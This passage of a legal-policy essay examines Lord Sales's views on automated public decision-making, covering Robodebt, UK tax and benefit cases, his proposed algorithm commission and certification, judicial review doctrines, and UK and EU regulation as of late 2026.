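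The government began averaging incomes in this way in 2015 and automated this on a large scale in 2016. The Federal Court first declared such a debt unlawful in November 2019, about four years after the practice began, in a test case brought by Deanna Amato. Even then, the court made its order by consent because the government had conceded the point. In June 2021 a judge approved the settlement of a class action that followed. By then it was clear that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. It later refunded the money it had collected from these claims. A Royal Commission, Australia's most formal kind of public inquiry, also investigated.

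The error in Robodebt was arithmetic that a schoolchild could follow, and a government had chosen to rely on it, although Sales treats the scheme mainly as an example of a machine's mistakes. Automation mattered because it let the government send out enormous numbers of demands, while each recipient had to find the records to disprove theirs. Hundreds of thousands of people paid. The case strongly supports Sales's view that individual rights are not enough, but it only weakly supports the view that power had passed to the people who wrote the software. The courts had the power to stop the scheme but acted very late.

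### A penalty without an officer

In the British case of *Khan Properties* (2017), the First-tier Tribunal found that a computer had automatically issued a £100 penalty for filing a tax return late. Tax legislation required an officer of the Revenue to make the decision. In social security law, however, Parliament had passed a 1998 Act that expressly allowed a computer to make decisions if an officer was responsible for its operation. According to Sales, the tribunal inferred from this contrast that an automated tax penalty was invalid.

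Parliament then changed the law. Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020 allows the Revenue to do anything a tax officer could do, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise". The section also applies retrospectively, with some exceptions.

The constitution appears to have worked here. A tribunal required a computer system to comply with the words of a statute, and Parliament chose to permit the system when it could have insisted that an officer look at every penalty. But Parliament gave its permission only after the practice had begun, and by 2020 the practice would have been expensive to undo. The permission is also extremely broad. It covers all the functions of tax officers, from routine penalties to decisions that call for judgment, and does not specify how a computer should exercise them. Parliament left the contents of the programs to the Revenue and its contractors.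 Sales's argument is stronger if "democratic control" means control over those contents than if it means the power to permit or forbid automation.

Requiring a human decision-maker does not always help the citizen. In the Australian case of *Pintarich* (2018), the tax authority sent a taxpayer a computer-generated letter that appeared to settle what he owed. A majority held that the letter was not a decision, because a decision requires a "mental process of reaching a conclusion". An officer was therefore free to make a less generous decision later. The dissenting judge thought the legal concept of a decision should be adapted as technology changes.

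Sales would prefer Parliament to address automation expressly, but he doubts that it will find the time. If it doesn't, judges will have to decide whether older statutes permit automation. They may be limited in how broadly they can interpret the words. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that a tax exemption for "newspapers" did not cover digital editions, because the new technology had produced a different kind of thing. In his Prato paper, Sales drew on the law on outsourcing to suggest another limit, that a public body should not transfer a power to an automated system if it may not transfer that power to a contractor.

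### Human officials are opaque too

Software can make it easier to check how a decision was reached. Nobody can inspect an official's mind, and an official may give a respectable reason for a decision made on a whim. Judges are wary of reasons that a public body produces only after its decision is challenged. Sales said in 2023 that a well-designed program can leave an audit trail, a record of what it did in each case, which helps both the citizen and anyone reviewing the decision. A program that applies written rules can record every step more reliably than an official could remember it, so that a reviewer can repeat the calculation and get the same answer.

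In Singapore, Sales raised an objection to his own argument. An audit trail is useful only if people can understand it, and many systems are too complex for that, or their owners keep them confidential. With a machine-learning model, the record may show which facts went in and which score came out, but not why those facts produced that score. A language model can supply an explanation in good English when asked, but that explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. A court would have reason to treat it as warily as reasons an official offers only after making a decision.

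People can also deal with a secretive official without seeing into anyone's head. In the *Doody* case, the House of Lords required a home secretary who set a prisoner's tariff to show "how his mind is working". An official can answer a letter, reconsider when a new fact turns up, or lose a job for lying. The comparison probably favours software for simple rules and officials for decisions that need judgment, provided that someone outside the organisation can see the record. A perfect audit trail that stayed inside the Home Office would not help the couples whom the department selects for investigation.

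### Buying what nobody can inspect

Public bodies often cannot see the record either. In 2023 Sales observed that contractors may be unwilling to share details of their training data with a public authority, even on confidential terms and even before it has agreed to adopt the system. If they did, many authorities would lack the money or expertise to understand the details. *Bridges* requires a police force to enquire about bias, but the force may have no one able to judge the answers. In Singapore, Sales warned that public authorities could become "rule-takers" of norms that the private sector decides. He noted that saving money is the main motive for adopting AI when budgets are tight.

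The companies involved are also few and mostly foreign. Legal Cheek's *Supreme Court president raises alarm over AI deciding legal cases* (2026) quotes Lord Reed, the Supreme Court's president, as saying that AI belongs to "a small number of companies collected in one country only", which makes it hard to regulate. His description omits China's AI companies, but a British minister would have no more authority over them than over American ones.

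Language models have made inspection harder than it was when Sales first described the problem. A department that commissions a program to calculate benefits can require access to the code in the contract, and a competent programmer can then find the rule that reduces somebody's payment. If the department instead rents access to a general-purpose model, there is no written rule to find, and the department usually gets neither the training data nor access to the model's internal workings. It can test the model on sample cases, but the company may later replace the model with a new version, which may change the results of borderline cases without any minister having decided that they should change.

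## What Sales proposes and what has been done

In 2019 Sales proposed an expert commission to inspect code on the public's behalf. The state would employ coding technicians to staff it, assisted by lawyers and ethicists. Companies would show the commission commercially sensitive code on the strict condition that it stayed confidential. The commission would hear from interested people and groups, and would publish as much of each review as it could. Ministers, MPs, judges and the public could all use its findings.

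### How the algorithm commission would work

The commission would review important programs before use (ex ante) and again after they had been running for a while (ex post). Sales compared the first stage with the work of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which checks draft legislation and reports any problems. He thought early checks were especially important for code because a running program applies its rules so quickly and rigidly. Later review would catch faults that appear only in practice. He expected the commission to rely more on testing after release for private companies' programs, because the companies are scattered around the world and the commission would need some way of finding out which programs mattered.

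Judges could also send a program to the commission and receive a neutral report on how it worked. Otherwise each side would call its own experts and cross-examine the other's, which is slow, expensive and unusual in judicial review. In the universal credit case about paydays, a neutral report could have helped the judges choose between officials' very different estimates of what a solution would cost.

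Sales explained how the commission would address his three problems of ignorance, secrecy and rigidity. Its technicians would supply the knowledge that lawyers, politicians and the public lack. Its confidential access would let somebody outside the company read secret code, and it would publish what it safely could in its reports. His answer to rigidity is weaker. He said the commission's experts would understand that code is fallible and malleable, and could "constantly remind" government, Parliament and the courts of this. A reminder may persuade a minister to have a program rewritten, but it does not help a claimant whose unusual case the program is about to get wrong. For such claimants, Sales separately suggested "a sort of 'advanced search option'", which would let a dissatisfied person fill in a much longer form and have the case assessed in more detail.

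He offered two models for a commission that did more than supply information. It could be a regulator, like those for the utilities, ensuring that critical coding services were available to everyone and met the relevant standards. More ambitiously, it could resemble a constitutional court and enforce basic principles that all code had to comply with, including human rights. It might then refer human rights questions to the ordinary courts, just as those courts would refer coding questions to the commission.

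Sales did not say what would happen if the commission and a government department disagreed. If the commission could only publish reports, it might tell the public that a fraud-detection tool was biased while the department went on using it. Its unelected technicians would have much more power if it could order changes, as a regulator usually can, or forbid the tool altogether, as a constitutional court might.

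Sales raised two objections to his own proposal. He admitted that proper scrutiny "will not be cheap", but thought the cost proportionate to the risks. He also saw a danger in "an expert elite monitoring an expert elite", but replied that this was partly unavoidable, since the public needs experts to carry out checks it cannot make itself, and that open procedures and reports would reduce the danger. But openness conflicts with the promise of confidentiality. If the commission approves a program whose code it cannot publish, outsiders have to trust the commission. They would still be better off than they are now, when they often have to trust the company selling the program.

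### Certification as a narrower version

*Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* (Williams, 2022) made a similar proposal, starting from the *Bridges* judgment, which required a police force to check its facial recognition software for bias even though the supplier kept the training data confidential. Williams doubted that suppliers would hand over such data. A summary of the data would not solve the problem either, because the police would have to trust it and the supplier might fear revealing too much. Williams therefore suggested "regulatory verification", in which an outside body sees the confidential data, as the patent office does, and awards a "kitemark", a British mark of product quality. A public body that used a certified system would then comply with its equality duty.

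In 2023 Sales called this "not dissimilar" to his own idea, and suggested that public authorities might ask the commission for an opinion or a certificate before they adopted a system. Certification would give companies a reason to cooperate, since public bodies would find a certified product safer to buy. The certifying body would also have less to do, because it would test for particular faults and not have to judge what code in general ought to do.

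Even a narrow test involves value judgments because, as Williams points out, different measures of a system's quality can give different answers. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and that a tool flags 100 claims, including 40 of the fraudulent ones. It is right about 930 claims, so its accuracy is 93%, although a tool that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate. Its sensitivity, the share of frauds that it catches, is 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, is only 40%, and 60 honest people come under suspicion. Before anyone could certify the tool, somebody would have to decide how many honest claimants the department may investigate to catch 40 frauds. Williams wants public authorities to make such policy decisions and answer for them.

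### From legislation to the courts

Sales said in 2019 that it was "not realistic" to expect the common law, which judges develop case by case, to play a major role, because it changes slowly and the problems are highly technical. He thought the main response had to come from legislation. In Singapore in August 2025, he expected more from judges. The UK, Canada and Singapore had not passed comprehensive AI laws, and he thought judicial review would probably fill some of the gaps. He also thought that, besides correcting past mistakes, a ruling about one system could influence the design of the next, because government lawyers take judgments into account when they write new policies.

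The commission meanwhile became less prominent. It was still one of his main suggestions in 2023, but in September 2024 and November 2025 it appeared only in a footnote, and he did not mention it in Singapore, although that lecture compared different ways of regulating automated government. He may still have supported it. In November 2025 he told government lawyers that Parliament was best placed to guide officials on automation, and that developing judicial review "will not be a complete answer". But judges must decide the cases that reach them, whether or not Parliament has acted.

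### What judges could do

Sales's proposals for judges begin with the rule against fettering discretion. An official to whom Parliament has given discretion must be willing to consider each case, and acts unlawfully if she follows a policy so rigidly that nothing the applicant says could make a difference. A housing officer who always accepts a program's ranking of applicants may break this rule. Sales thinks that where discretion matters, courts may allow AI only as an aid, for example to flag cases for a closer look. The official would have to show that she had considered all the relevant data and had the authority and competence to change the result. Williams gives the example of formulas that councils used to allocate disability benefits, which English courts accepted partly because the result was "only a starting point".

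This rule could restore some of the flexibility that Sales found missing from code, if the official actually reconsiders. Williams notes that in *Bridges* the Court of Appeal gave little weight to the requirement that two people agree before the police acted on a match, partly because people make mistakes too.

Another rule prevents officials from handing a decision to someone Parliament did not choose. Civil servants may decide in a minister's name, under what lawyers call the *Carltona* principle, but Sales warns against assuming that computers may too. But in 2024 he also suggested that courts could treat the will of the computer as the will of the authority, which would remain answerable for every result. Automated decisions might be unlawful under the first approach, but the second accepts them. *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* (2025) lends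 some support to the second. It argues that even in a "fully" automated system, people decide how to develop the system and where to use it, and the law should not overlook their responsibility.

Most of his other proposals concern evidence. In judicial review a public authority does not normally have to hand over its documents. Instead it owes the court a duty of candour, which means it must explain the relevant facts fully, even those that damage its case. In 2022 the Divisional Court accepted that this duty applies before a claim starts, but in 2023 it said that the duty usually arises once a judge has given permission for the claim to proceed. Sales prefers the earlier point for automated decisions, because a claimant may need to know how a system works to persuade a judge that she has an arguable case. He also expects courts to hear more expert evidence, sometimes with cross-examination,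 and to extend the three-month time limit more readily. If a claimant needs to see secret code, a court could restrict access to a small group of named people, as courts do in patent cases.

A claimant must normally prove that a decision was unlawful. Where there are signs of a systemic fault, Sales would shift the burden and require the authority to explain how its system works and what results it produces, because the authority has the information. Courts in other fields already expect the party with the information to provide it. In a 2023 environmental case, the claimant argued that it could not afford to put up money for the other side's costs. The court rejected this argument because the claimant had not said which of its supporters might pay.

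In 2024 Sales went further, saying that if the authority could not explain its system, courts might have to presume that the decision was unlawful and order a human official to make it again. He left this presumption out when he spoke to government lawyers fourteen months later. The omission may make little practical difference, because an authority that has to explain its system and cannot will probably lose anyway. But a presumption would have warned departments that if they bought a system nobody could explain, they might lose any challenge to it. Without one, each judge has to decide what follows when an authority cannot explain its system.

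A successful claim also raises the problem of everyone else the system has treated the same way. Sales wants courts to be creative with their orders, so that the claimant gets justice but the authority has time to repair an expensive and generally effective system instead of scrapping it. This would suit universal credit, where the fault affected a minority of claimants, but would be much harder to justify for a scheme like Robodebt, whose central calculation was wrong.

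### Challenges to whole systems

Sales himself has helped to limit how far courts can review a system as a whole. He and Lord Burnett wrote the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *R (on the application of A) (Appellant) v Secretary of State* (2021), and the other three judges agreed, according to the press summary. A, a convicted child sex offender, challenged government guidance to the police about telling members of the public of such offenders' pasts. He argued that the guidance did not explain well enough when the police had to hear from the offender before telling anyone.

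The court held that a policy is unlawful if it approves or encourages unlawful conduct, and that this guidance did not. A court may also ask whether officials can operate the policy lawfully, or whether it is clear from the outset that they will deal unlawfully with "a material and identifiable number of cases". A had wanted a wider test that would make a policy unlawful if it created an unacceptable risk of unfairness. The judges rejected this test because it did not show which risks were unacceptable and would intrude on the government's work. It might also require courts to carry out statistical exercises, which they are not well equipped to do.

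Sales had been more generous in 2019, when he said that challenges to algorithms, even before their adoption, were "in line with recent decisions on unfairness challenges to entire administrative systems", and cited the 2015 *Detention Action* case as an example. In November 2025 he told the government's lawyers to treat the approach in *Detention Action* with caution because of *R (A)*. He offered two responses to systemic faults, the shifted burden of explanation and, in the footnote, referral to an algorithm commission, which could do the technical work that judges cannot.

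The reasoning in *R (A)* does not apply straightforwardly to code. The court did not want to discourage public authorities from issuing guidance, which is useful and which officials can apply lawfully even when it is incomplete. When a program takes the decision itself, an official cannot make up for a gap in it. Sales acknowledged in 2023 that algorithms "are not the same as policies" and that the law might need to develop. For a written rule such as the universal credit calculation, a lawyer can use a calendar to identify the affected cases in advance, so the test in *R (A)* may not be much of an obstacle to a challenge. The test is a bigger obstacle to challenging a model that scores people for risk, because the evidence is likely to be statistical, such as a finding that the model wrongly flags one group more often than another. Equality law may then offer a better route, as it did in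 *Bridges*, but only for some kinds of unfairness.

### The position in late 2026

The UK has no algorithm commission. The AI Security Institute probably comes closest in expertise. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) says the institute has more than 100 technical specialists, who independently test the most advanced AI systems. The minister added that the country "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks, which is close to Sales's reason for wanting a commission. The institute shows that the state can recruit the experts he had in mind. But it studies the most powerful models, and Sales also wanted somebody to check ordinary programs, such as one that calculates a benefit.

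There is no dedicated AI bill either. The government wants international agreement first and hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to get it, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026).

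Ministers have instead sought powers through a cyber security bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a clause ministers proposed in October that would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause would give the government some of the access that Sales wanted for an independent commission.

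His demand for published information has had more success. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form on which public bodies describe tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly. It covers training and testing data, and the guidance suggests several kinds of impact assessment. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use it. But there were only 33 published records in January 2025. The Public Law Project had found more than 40 government algorithms by April 2023, as Sales mentioned at the time. Departments also write their own entries, and no independent expert checks them against the code.

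The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on decisions that a computer makes alone. Previously, people had a right not to be subject to such decisions if the effects were significant, unless a contract, legislation or their own consent allowed them. Sales explains that the new Act keeps this restriction only for especially sensitive data, such as medical records. In other cases, an organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. A department could therefore use a program to decide a claim from earnings and dates alone, provided the claimant could ask for an official to intervene. This partly provides the second look that Sales proposed in 2019, but it depends on claimants knowing enough to ask, and nobody independent has to examine the program before it is used.

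The EU's AI Act comes closer to his 2019 call for "legal obligations on those who design and operate" these systems. It treats systems that help decide who receives public benefits as high-risk. Their providers, usually the companies that develop them, must guard against bias in the training data and make the results understandable to the public bodies that use them. Authorities buying a system must make sure that the provider has met these duties. Sales thinks this will reduce the risk that authorities simply accept rules made by the private sector. He also warns that the Act may be so cautious that it holds back useful innovation. Its bans on the most dangerous uses have applied since February 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for systems like these until December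 2027 at the latest.

Under the Act, regulators can in some circumstances demand a system's source code and must keep it confidential, much as Sales's commission would. But most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance before a sale. British companies that sell in the EU have to follow the Act, but the British government does not. The Act also excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The universal credit calculation, the kind of code Sales mainly had in mind in 2019, would therefore probably not be covered even if the UK adopted the same law.
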